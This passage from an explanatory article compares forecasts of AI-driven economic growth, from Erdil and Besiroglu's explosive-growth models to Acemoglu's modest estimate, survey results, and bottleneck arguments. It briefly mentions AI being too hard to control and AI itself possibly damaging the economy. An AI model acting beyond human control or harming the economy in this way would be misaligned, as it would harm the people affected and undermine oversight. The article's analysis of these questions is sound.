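The 3.3% case shows that full automation does not guarantee explosive growth. With full automation, investment can sustain growth indefinitely, but growth is fast only if the machines are cheap compared with what they produce.

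Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap they would have to be. Their model has ordinary capital and AI workers, the economy invests in both, and technology never improves. Using American figures, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI that does one person's work costs less than

*s*^(10/7) × $150,000

At an investment rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate the actual cost is also about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices, if an AI needs as much computing power as a human brain and the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. An average American worker produces well over $100,000 a year, so such a machine would pay for itself quickly.

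The estimate is therefore at the threshold, and how many operations the brain performs is very uncertain. If it performs 10^16 a second, each AI worker costs ten times as much and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost tenfold in a little over eight years. Better software could also lower the cost.

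Several omissions make the result look stronger than it is. The calculation ignores wear and tear. If AI hardware and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the economy would need to invest 40% of its output instead of 20%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but Western countries generally have not. The calculation also leaves out the robots needed for physical work and any rise in chip prices as companies rushed to buy chips. However, Erdil and Besiroglu find that construction delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

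It is also unclear who would consume the output. When a population doubles, twice as many people buy roughly the same things. AI workers add to production without adding human customers, so each person would have to consume far more, possibly without any new products to buy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth much harder if AI failed to speed up research. They reply that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standards of the richest residents would increase output many times over without any new technology.

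### Adding research

Growth at *sA* − *δ* can be fast, but it is steady, and it keeps accelerating only if something keeps raising *A*, most obviously research. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's 2020 review of economic models, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, covers outcomes from a moderate acceleration to output that approaches infinity in a finite time. The outcome depends heavily on what AI automates. If AI replaces workers only in producing goods and services, growth can settle at a new, higher rate. If it also replaces researchers, technology improves faster as the economy grows, and growth may never settle.

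Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition for this. Suppose output rises by 1%, and the economy uses the extra to buy 1% more capital and 1% more research. The capital raises output by *d*%, and the research eventually raises productivity by *r*%, where *r* is the returns parameter for the economy as a whole and not just for software. If

*r* + *d* > 1

then each round of investment pays for a larger one, and growth is superexponential.

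They take *r* from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work implies about 0.32 for the American economy. Research alone could not sustain an acceleration at that level. While people do the work, *d* is about a third, so the sum of *r* and *d* is about 0.65 and growth does not keep accelerating. If machines can replace people, doubling all the physical inputs should double output, which makes *d* 1 and the sum 1.32. Shortages of land or energy could lower *d*, but it would have to fall below 0.68 to prevent the acceleration.

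This explains why economists who think ideas are getting harder to find can still take explosive growth seriously. Software research needs an *r* above 1 to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. An automated economy can accelerate with a much lower *r* because it also builds more machines. But building them takes time, and the construction would show up in GDP.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the same mechanism explains much of economic history, including the long acceleration in growth as the population rose. Around 1900, richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more workers and the acceleration ended. AI could restore the link by letting investment produce workers. The historical evidence for this is weak, though, because estimates of output in the distant past are unreliable. Some economists also consider institutions a more fundamental cause of growth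 than the number of people having ideas.

### Research sectors that feed one another

A single value of *r* for the whole economy doesn't capture the differences between software, chips and everything else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a colleague (2026), models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

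Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and chips increase the amount of research AI can do, which improves software and chips further. As an invented example, suppose AI does all the research on both, and 1% more research eventually makes software 0.6% better and chips 0.3% better. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration by itself. With both improving, the original 1% leads to a further 0.9% more research, so each round of gains is smaller than the last and the loop gradually dies out.

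Better technology also raises output, and companies can spend part of the extra income on more chips for research. If this economic loop adds another 0.2%, the original 1% now leads to 1.1%, and progress accelerates. Davidson and colleagues derive that, in general, growth becomes superexponential when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

The example also shows why a small amount of automation outside software can matter. If the total is already close to 1, even a weak connection to the rest of the economy can push it above 1. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that output becomes infinite in the model, though some limit would prevent this in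 reality.

The six-year figure is conditional on software research being fully automated, so it is not a prediction of when that will happen. It also depends on relationships estimated from recent AI progress continuing to hold when research is moving many times faster. Bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, but the speed of that automation is also an assumption.

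The simulation is also better evidence for explosive growth than for a gradual takeoff. If output became infinite after six years, its first one-year doubling would begin by the end of the fifth year at the latest. A slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would require output to double over four years before then, so growth would have to average 19% a year for most of those five years. That is plausible only if growth rises almost immediately or was already high when software research was fully automated. Christiano's argument about weaker AI, unlike the feedback loops, is a reason to expect that growth would already be high.

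### The odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, so a recovery from a disaster does not count. They consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to last for decades across much of the world | Unlikely |
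| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | It would probably take 40 years at most | Unlikely |
| AI is too hard to control | People would have to keep a large share of all tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Statistical agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new technology | Very unlikely |
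| People prefer human services | The preference would have to cover much of the economy | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them let investment replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | The limits are still far away | Very unlikely |

Even if each objection is unlikely to succeed, there is a good chance that at least one will. If, for illustration, "unlikely" means 15%, "very unlikely" means 5% and the objections are independent, the chance that all nine fail is only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. If large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around several of the obstacles these objections describe, which makes it more likely that all nine fail.

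They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all the work people do, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They also give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen this century. These estimates are consistent only if such automation is close to certain. In a 2021 report that they cite, Davidson gave explosive growth this century a 30% probability if AI is sufficiently advanced.

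Their reply on regulation applies to Yudkowsky's claim that rules would keep growth on trend. Because AI offers both wealth and military strength, they expect governments to treat it more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, than like nuclear power. They also point to England's attempts, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and the government eventually repealed them. This is good evidence that rules seldom keep a valuable technology in one country, but weaker evidence about planning rules or medical licensing, which many countries have enforced for decades even though they slow growth.

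Slow automation is a serious threat to explosive growth, because the growth rate depends heavily on how long automation takes. Suppose that full automation eventually makes output 10,000 times as large. If that increase is spread evenly over 35 years, output grows 30% a year, just enough to meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. Over 80 years, it grows only 12% a year. They expect growth to be uneven even if automation is steady, slow at first and very fast near the end, because the last tasks that AI takes over hold back the rest. In that case, growth could look ordinary for many years before it became explosive.

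All these models also describe economies that nobody has observed. Economists estimated the returns to research and capital in economies where people did nearly all the thinking, and no country has ever grown by 30% a year for long. This is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu give for not being highly confident that explosive growth will happen, though they think high confidence that it won't happen is equally unjustified. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity or computers can accept every equation here and still forecast modest growth, if they believe AI won't replace nearly all human labour at a low enough cost.

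## The case for modest extra growth

Economists who forecast modest growth usually start with the work people do today. They estimate how much of it AI will take over or speed up within about ten years, and how much money that will save firms. The totals are small because AI suits only some tasks, firms adopt it for only some of those, and it saves a limited amount on each.

### Acemoglu's calculation

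The best-known estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in economics that year. He relies on Hulten's theorem. By this theorem, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises TFP by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of GDP and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy needs 0.2% fewer resources for the same output, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. For AI, the formula is

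TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of forecasts, lists the inputs Acemoglu used:

- Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP.
- Firms will find AI profitable for 23% of those tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6% of GDP.
- AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27%.
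- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%.

The TFP gain is therefore 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, compared with existing TFP growth of about 1% a year.

Cunningham's (2025) compendium *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* quotes a slightly higher figure, 0.71%, from the April 2024 version of the paper. Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. He expects smaller savings on tasks where a good decision depends on a lot of context, which lowers his estimate to below 0.53%.

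GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to allow for this in the long run, which would turn Acemoglu's 0.66% into about 1% of extra output per worker. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu's own figure for GDP is 1 to 1.5% over the decade.

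### Where the inputs came from

Two of the inputs come from research on early language models. The 20% comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in which people and a language model rated whether such a model could at least halve the time a task takes. The 27% is the average from two early experiments, one on writing with ChatGPT and one on customer support with an AI assistant. The 23% comes from research on a different technology, computer vision, in which Maja Svanberg and colleagues examined when automating a visual task would pay for itself.

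AI models have improved enormously since then, so all three figures could now be too low. A model that can work alone for hours can affect more tasks than a chatbot can, and may replace all the labour on a task instead of saving a quarter of it. Because the formula multiplies the three figures, doubling them all would make the gain eight times as large, but that would still be only 5.3% over ten years, or about half a percentage point a year.

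No set of inputs can produce explosive growth from this formula. Even if AI could do every task, every firm used it and labour became free, the formula would give a TFP increase of 60% over ten years, or 4.8% a year, because labour accounts for about 60% of costs in the whole economy. But Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, and an economy with free labour would look more like the one Erdil and Besiroglu describe, in which investment can buy unlimited numbers of new workers. Acemoglu's calculation is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of AI that helps with a small share of work, but not of AI that does nearly all of it.

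The calculation also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the paper presents itself as an account of AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could raise growth. It argues that even a mild change, such as scientists in more fields relying on computing-intensive methods, could double productivity growth. The objection to the paper's scope is fair, but it is less clear how much the omission matters over ten years, because a discovery raises productivity only after it becomes a product and firms adopt it.

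### What Acemoglu says now

In a July 2026 essay, Acemoglu again expects AI to take over about 5% of what people do within ten years, though he describes the number as "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*.

His reasons have changed somewhat. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the essay, he expects AI to be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks by the end of the 2020s, and these make up about 20% of work in the US economy. He then assumes that firms will automate about a quarter of this work within ten years, based on how electricity and computers spread. New York and London had central power stations in 1881, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. The 2024 paper got almost the same fraction from a study of what is profitable to automate. The similar fractions may be reassuring, but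 they reflect different limits, profitability and speed of adoption. Both limits could apply, or neither could if AI becomes much cheaper and spreads through software that firms already have.

Acemoglu accepts that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He thinks the forecast is holding up anyway, because few applications are both easy to adopt and able to change how firms produce things. His example is speech recognition, which he has used since 1997. A recent version of his software is advertised as 99% accurate, but the errors can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email. Even a very accurate system may save much less labour than its accuracy suggests if a person has to check everything it produces.

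The forecast also depends on how capable AI becomes. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He told Partridge, in *No need to run from the robots*, that he would probably have to rewrite his estimates if a company built AGI, but he did not think anyone would within five to ten years. His disagreement with people who expect explosive growth is therefore partly about technology. Productivity figures so far don't settle the disagreement. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small, as Acemoglu predicts, but most people who expect explosive growth expect it to come later.

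### Other forecasts from the same starting point

Other economists have used similar methods and reached higher estimates. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) updates the inputs to Acemoglu's framework. Aghion and Bunel did the same in 2024 and also compared AI with earlier technologies. The table also includes a 2024 forecast from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and a 2023 forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs, both as summarised by Cunningham.

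| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Assumptions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of TFP | AI takes on 4.6% of tasks and cuts their labour cost by 27% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 points of GDP, up to 2035 | Labour savings rise from 25% to 40% over several decades; no new or better products |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 points of TFP | AI saves 30% on each task; gains also lower costs in other industries |
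| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points of TFP from tasks, or 0.8–1.3 points of productivity growth from history | AI affects more tasks than Acemoglu assumes, or matches the digital or electricity boom |
| Goldman Sachs | Just under 1.5 points of labour productivity | AI can do office tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty; no robots |

The figures measure different things, so the gaps between them are somewhat smaller than they look. Aghion and Bunel's multiplier of 1.5 converts their 0.68 points of TFP growth into about 1 point of labour productivity growth, which is closer to Goldman Sachs's estimate.

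Aghion and Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu but get a ten-year gain of 6.8% instead of 0.66%, because they combine several higher assumptions. They assume that AI can affect 60% of GDP instead of 20%, that using it will be profitable for 50% of the affected tasks instead of 23%, and that it saves 40% of the labour cost instead of 27%. Their labour share is also slightly higher, at 57%. Each choice is arguable by itself, but their large combined effect is a good reason not to treat any of these forecasts as precise.

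None of the forecasts in the table assumes that AI keeps improving at close to its recent pace. Goldman Sachs assumes a fixed limit on the difficulty of tasks AI can handle. The OECD applies a fixed saving to each task. The Penn Wharton Budget Model allows AI to improve, but only enough to raise the labour savings from 25% to 40% over decades. In its projection, AI makes GDP 1.5% larger by 2035, nearly 3% larger by 2055 and 3.7% larger by 2075. The effect on annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and falls to less than 0.04 points by the end of the projection. It fades because once firms use AI wherever it is profitable, output stays higher but gets no further boost to its growth.

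Output grows much more if AI also speeds up innovation. In a 2023 estimate that Cunningham also summarises, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy, so output rises by 18% over ten years. With ordinary productivity growth of 1.5% a year added, output would be about 60% larger after 20 years. If faster innovation also adds a percentage point to growth every year, output nearly doubles over the same period. That extra point is an assumption, and no one has yet shown that it is the right size.

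Goldman Sachs also differs from the others over timing. Its ten-year boost starts only after widespread adoption, and it notes that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* reports that the bank expects the US economy to grow just over 2% a year for the next decade, which is much lower than a boost of 1.5 points would suggest. The wait for adoption may explain the difference, and slower growth in the workforce could also offset some of the gain.

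These forecasts all put AI's effect well short of explosive growth, but they are not independent of one another. The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe, about 0.2 points a year, uses Acemoglu's 23% and 27% figures unchanged, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses the same 23%. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed a boost of 1.5 points, partly because Goldman Sachs had forecast it, and modelled the consequences. If a few early studies are poor guides to later AI, most of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

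### A survey with the capabilities fixed

Karger and colleagues avoided some of this dependence by asking people directly. Their survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average to complete.

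Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. They estimated how likely each was and forecast the economy under it. The table shows some of the capabilities and the economists' answers.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs partly autonomous laboratories | Reduces years of research to months or days |
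| Freelance software jobs | Does half of those that take an expert a day | Does almost all that take an expert five days | Outperforms all freelance engineers |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Median GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

Multiplying each growth rate in the table by its probability and adding the results gives 2.5%, the same as the economists' median forecast when no scenario is specified, so their answers are consistent with each other. Doubling the probability of rapid progress to 28%, and reducing the other two probabilities in proportion, would raise the average only to 2.6%.

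A forecast of 2.5% still implies some effect from AI, since eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The economists also expected TFP growth to rise from about 1% to 1.2% a year by 2030. That increase is less than half the extra growth that the late-1990s computer boom arguably produced.

The four groups gave almost identical forecasts for the next few years. They differed more about the distant future, and most of all about the rapid scenario. In the next table, the 2030 and 2050 figures are average yearly growth over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The last column gives the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

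| Group | Overall, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | Rapid, 2030 | Rapid, 2050 | Range for rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The upper ends of these ranges are far above normal growth. If progress is rapid, the typical economist gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of at least 7% a year, which would double the US economy in about ten years. Combining all the economists' forecasts, including the outliers, gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 8.4%. Some AI experts expected growth well above 10%. But even in the rapid scenario, no group's median was near 20 or 30%, and the lower end of the economists' range is below today's growth rate.

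### Why respondents expected so little

The economists' most common reason for forecasting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption of AI. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues report that many expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains. Others cited the time needed to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Some doubted that a rich country could keep up double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some also worried that, in the rapid scenario, social unrest, war or AI itself could damage the economy.

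Respondents whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth emphasised scientific breakthroughs. They expected AI to bring advances in science, technology and government large enough to outweigh all these obstacles.

Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecasts better than the 2050 ones. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours by 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and with 62% by 2050. Yet their growth forecast rose only from 3.3% to 3.5%. So they must have thought that widespread use would bring limited gains, or that other things would offset the gains.

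One offsetting factor was a smaller workforce. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the fall. Because fewer people would be working, they expected labour productivity to grow faster than GDP, at 4% a year in the late 2040s. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, machines that replace workers add to the effective workforce, so people leaving their jobs need not hold back output. Most of the economists evidently did not expect machines to replace workers so completely or so cheaply.

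The survey has several weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more likely to be European than those contacted, although correcting for experience and region made little difference. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey displayed it prominently next to the questions. This could have pulled forecasts for an unfamiliar scenario towards familiar numbers.

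### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

The published forecasts in Cunningham's compendium range from Acemoglu's 0.07 points of extra growth a year to about 30 points from the GATE model by the research group Epoch. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that nearly all the economists in the compendium expect less than 3 points, while people in the AI industry expect much more.

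Some of the highest growth figures come from models whose creators do not fully believe the results. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not predict that US growth will average 30% a year over the next decade, even though the model produces such growth with reasonable inputs.

Cunningham concluded that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks the two sides differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and much less over how quickly it will spread or how easily it can replace people. The forecasts support his view because they are based on different technologies. Acemoglu multiplied the savings from early chatbots by a small share of tasks, while Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed in 2024 that AI would be able to do all work within 20 years and got growth of about 18% a year.

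Karger and colleagues' survey led them to the opposite conclusion. They divided the variance (a standard measure of spread) in the economists' growth forecasts into four parts. If you repeatedly chose a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist considered possible, the growth rates would vary widely. The table shows the sources of that spread.

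| Source of the spread in GDP growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists linked to differences between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% |

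Disagreement about how the same AI would affect the economy was therefore more than 50 times as important as disagreement about how fast AI will progress. But both were small compared with the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, which made up about 80% of the total.

The last two shares are small partly because the economists expected the scenarios to have similar effects on growth. A rough calculation gives a similarly small share. The rapid scenario has a probability of 0.14, and forecast growth under it is about 1 percentage point higher than under the other two, so the variance between it and the rest is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12. That is about 5% of the total variance in the forecasts, which is 2.2. If the economists had expected 20% growth in the rapid scenario, the same formula would give 38, and uncertainty about whether AI progress would be rapid would far outweigh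 the other sources of variance.

So the two findings are compatible. Cunningham compared published forecasts, including several that assume AI will do nearly all work, and found that assumptions about technology explain much of the gap. In the survey, economists given the same descriptions of AI still disagreed about growth, but this does not show that Acemoglu and someone predicting 30% growth would still disagree if they expected the same AI.

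The survey's method could also hide some disagreement about AI. Each scenario combined software and robots, so two people could choose the same one while imagining different technologies. Those who departed from the descriptions usually imagined better software and worse robots. The rapid scenario covered everything from just above moderate progress to much more extreme progress. Karger and colleagues believe these problems had only a small effect, because respondents' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

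Some economists expect rapid progress in AI but not explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. They think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, so their forecast probably doesn't come from a failure to take AI seriously.

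### Paying people to change their minds

If the two sides disagree only because they don't know each other's best arguments, careful discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, tried such a discussion in a 2022 tournament described in Asterisk Magazine. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5%, and the median AI expert said 25%.

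The organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning clearly and for correctly predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their median to 2.5% while the AI experts stayed at 25%, which widened the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

Participants had dozens of other questions to answer, so they may not have studied this one closely. The institute therefore ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not move closer together either.

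One of the two debaters in *The Great Inflection?*, a sceptic of explosive growth, says in the Asterisk essay that the arguments on both sides are weak. Economic models can produce either explosive growth or business as usual, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet check. People therefore fall back on beliefs they formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence that has nothing to do with AI. An economist who has studied a century of fairly steady growth needs a lot of evidence before expecting that pattern to break.

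This explanation is plausible, and it fits the survey respondents' frequent appeals to electricity and personal computers. The choice of question probably also contributed. Nothing participants could learn in two months would show whether the world economy will grow by 15% in some year before 2100, so neither side had much reason to change its view.

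## How far bottlenecks limit growth from abundant AI

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect only modest growth even from very capable AI, and bottlenecks are the main theoretical reason they could be right. A bottleneck is a task or input that stays slow or scarce and so limits total output, however fast everything else improves. If AI can design a thousand houses a day but a town has only enough builders for ten a year, the town gets ten houses a year. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how much output can grow despite them and how long they would last.

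### How easily tasks replace one another

Economists measure the strength of a bottleneck by the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one task or input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one task, relative to another, when its relative cost falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so much more of the cheaper task that they spend a larger share of their money on it, and plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If it is below 1, they spend a smaller share on the cheaper task, and the scarce tasks limit how much they can produce.

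The standard formula for combining tasks is simple when the elasticity is 0.5. Let *s* be the share of today's costs that goes to the tasks AI takes over. Suppose AI multiplies the output of those tasks by *x* and every other task stays as it is. Total output, compared with today's, is then

output = 1 / (*s*/*x* + 1 − *s*)

The table shows the result when AI takes over 30% of tasks by cost, with two higher elasticities for comparison.

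| Output of AI's tasks multiplied by | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 7.9 | 104 |
| 1 million | 1.43 | 63 | 90,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold improvement brings most of the gain, and the next hundred-thousandfold improvement adds about 4% to total output. AI could therefore become vastly better at those tasks while output hardly changed. At an elasticity of 2, the same improvement would transform the economy.

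There is little evidence on which column is right. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. All these estimates come from economies in which people did nearly all the cognitive work.

### When 30% of tasks become free

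If the 30% of tasks become free and unlimited, the term *s*/*x* disappears and output rises to 1/0.7, or 1.43 times its old level. Spread over ten years, that 43% gain adds 3.6% a year.

This assumes that the workers and machines that used to do those tasks stand idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each remaining task gets 43% more workers and machines and produces 43% more. Total output is then 1.43 × 1.43, or 2.04 times its old level, which is growth of 7.4% a year over ten years.

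The actual rise in output would probably lie between the two, because people don't change occupations easily. Korinek and colleagues looked at unemployed Americans from cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) who found jobs between 2010 and 2019. Only 19% of them took a job outside those occupations. The rise also depends heavily on the elasticity. If it were 0.25 instead of 0.5, output would rise by only 13% with the freed inputs idle and 61% with them all moved.

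The gain happens only once. After the ten years, growth falls back to its old rate unless AI takes over more tasks, and the later tasks are worth much more than the early ones.

| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output, freed inputs idle | Growth per year over ten years | Output, freed inputs moved | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 3.6% | 2.0 | 7.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 7.2% | 4 | 15% |
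| 70% | 3.3 | 13% | 11 | 27% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 100 | 58% |
| 99% | 100 | 58% | 10,000 | 151% |

Going from 90% to 99% of tasks multiplies output by as much as the first 90% did. At 100%, the formula sets no limit on output, and the economy becomes the one Erdil and Besiroglu describe, where machines can do everything. Two people who agree that the elasticity is 0.5 can therefore expect very different growth if one thinks AI will stall at half of all tasks and the other thinks it will reach nearly all.

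Growth depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If that share falls by 2% a year (from 50% to 49%, for example) and all the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks, output grows by 1/0.98² − 1, or about 4% a year. If the share falls by 10% a year, output grows by 23%. Machines have been taking over human tasks for centuries without pushing growth in the richest countries much above 2% for long. AI would raise growth through this channel only if it took over the remaining tasks faster than earlier machines did.

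### The Baumol effect and weak links

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why the parts of an economy that improve slowly come to dominate it. Suppose factories learn to make televisions with far fewer workers, while childcare needs as many as ever. Nurseries compete with other employers for staff, so they have to raise wages as the economy gets richer, and childcare becomes more expensive compared with televisions. A growing share of spending goes to the work that improves most slowly, which slows overall growth. In the 30% example, once AI makes its tasks ten times as plentiful, their share of spending falls from 30% to about 4%, so further improvements in them add little to growth.

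The slow-moving work can be inessential and even easy to automate. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the pay of a Starbucks barista in Washington, about $17.50 an hour plus tips, with the average wage in India, $2 to $3. Machines can already pour coffee, but the barista's wage is high because people in rich cities can afford to pay a person to do it.

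Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti estimate how much automation contributed to past American growth. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. A firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does.

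Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving. They calculate that 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

Their projections also include research, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe these numbers as preliminary. They identified which tasks businesses automated in each period by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

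Jones reaches these results even though he expects AI to improve quickly. According to Stanford GSB (2026), he thinks AI will match the best software engineers at everything they do on a computer within five years, if it hasn't already. But he thinks most jobs outside software include parts that are difficult or impossible to automate.

### The case against double-digit growth soon

Several people in the AI industry have forecast growth far above anything in Jones and Tonetti's historical case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year and beyond in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, who quote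 all three, take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year, although two doublings in a decade would need only about 15% a year.

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They first ask how large a rise in income people expect, because growth rates that sound small compound into very large changes. An economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. If growth starts low and rises gradually, it must eventually be even faster to reach the same level in the same time.

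They agree that explosive growth is possible in theory, and say that a slightly modified textbook model produces it easily. Their objection is that five things would all have to be true in practice:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy large amounts of economic value.
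- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

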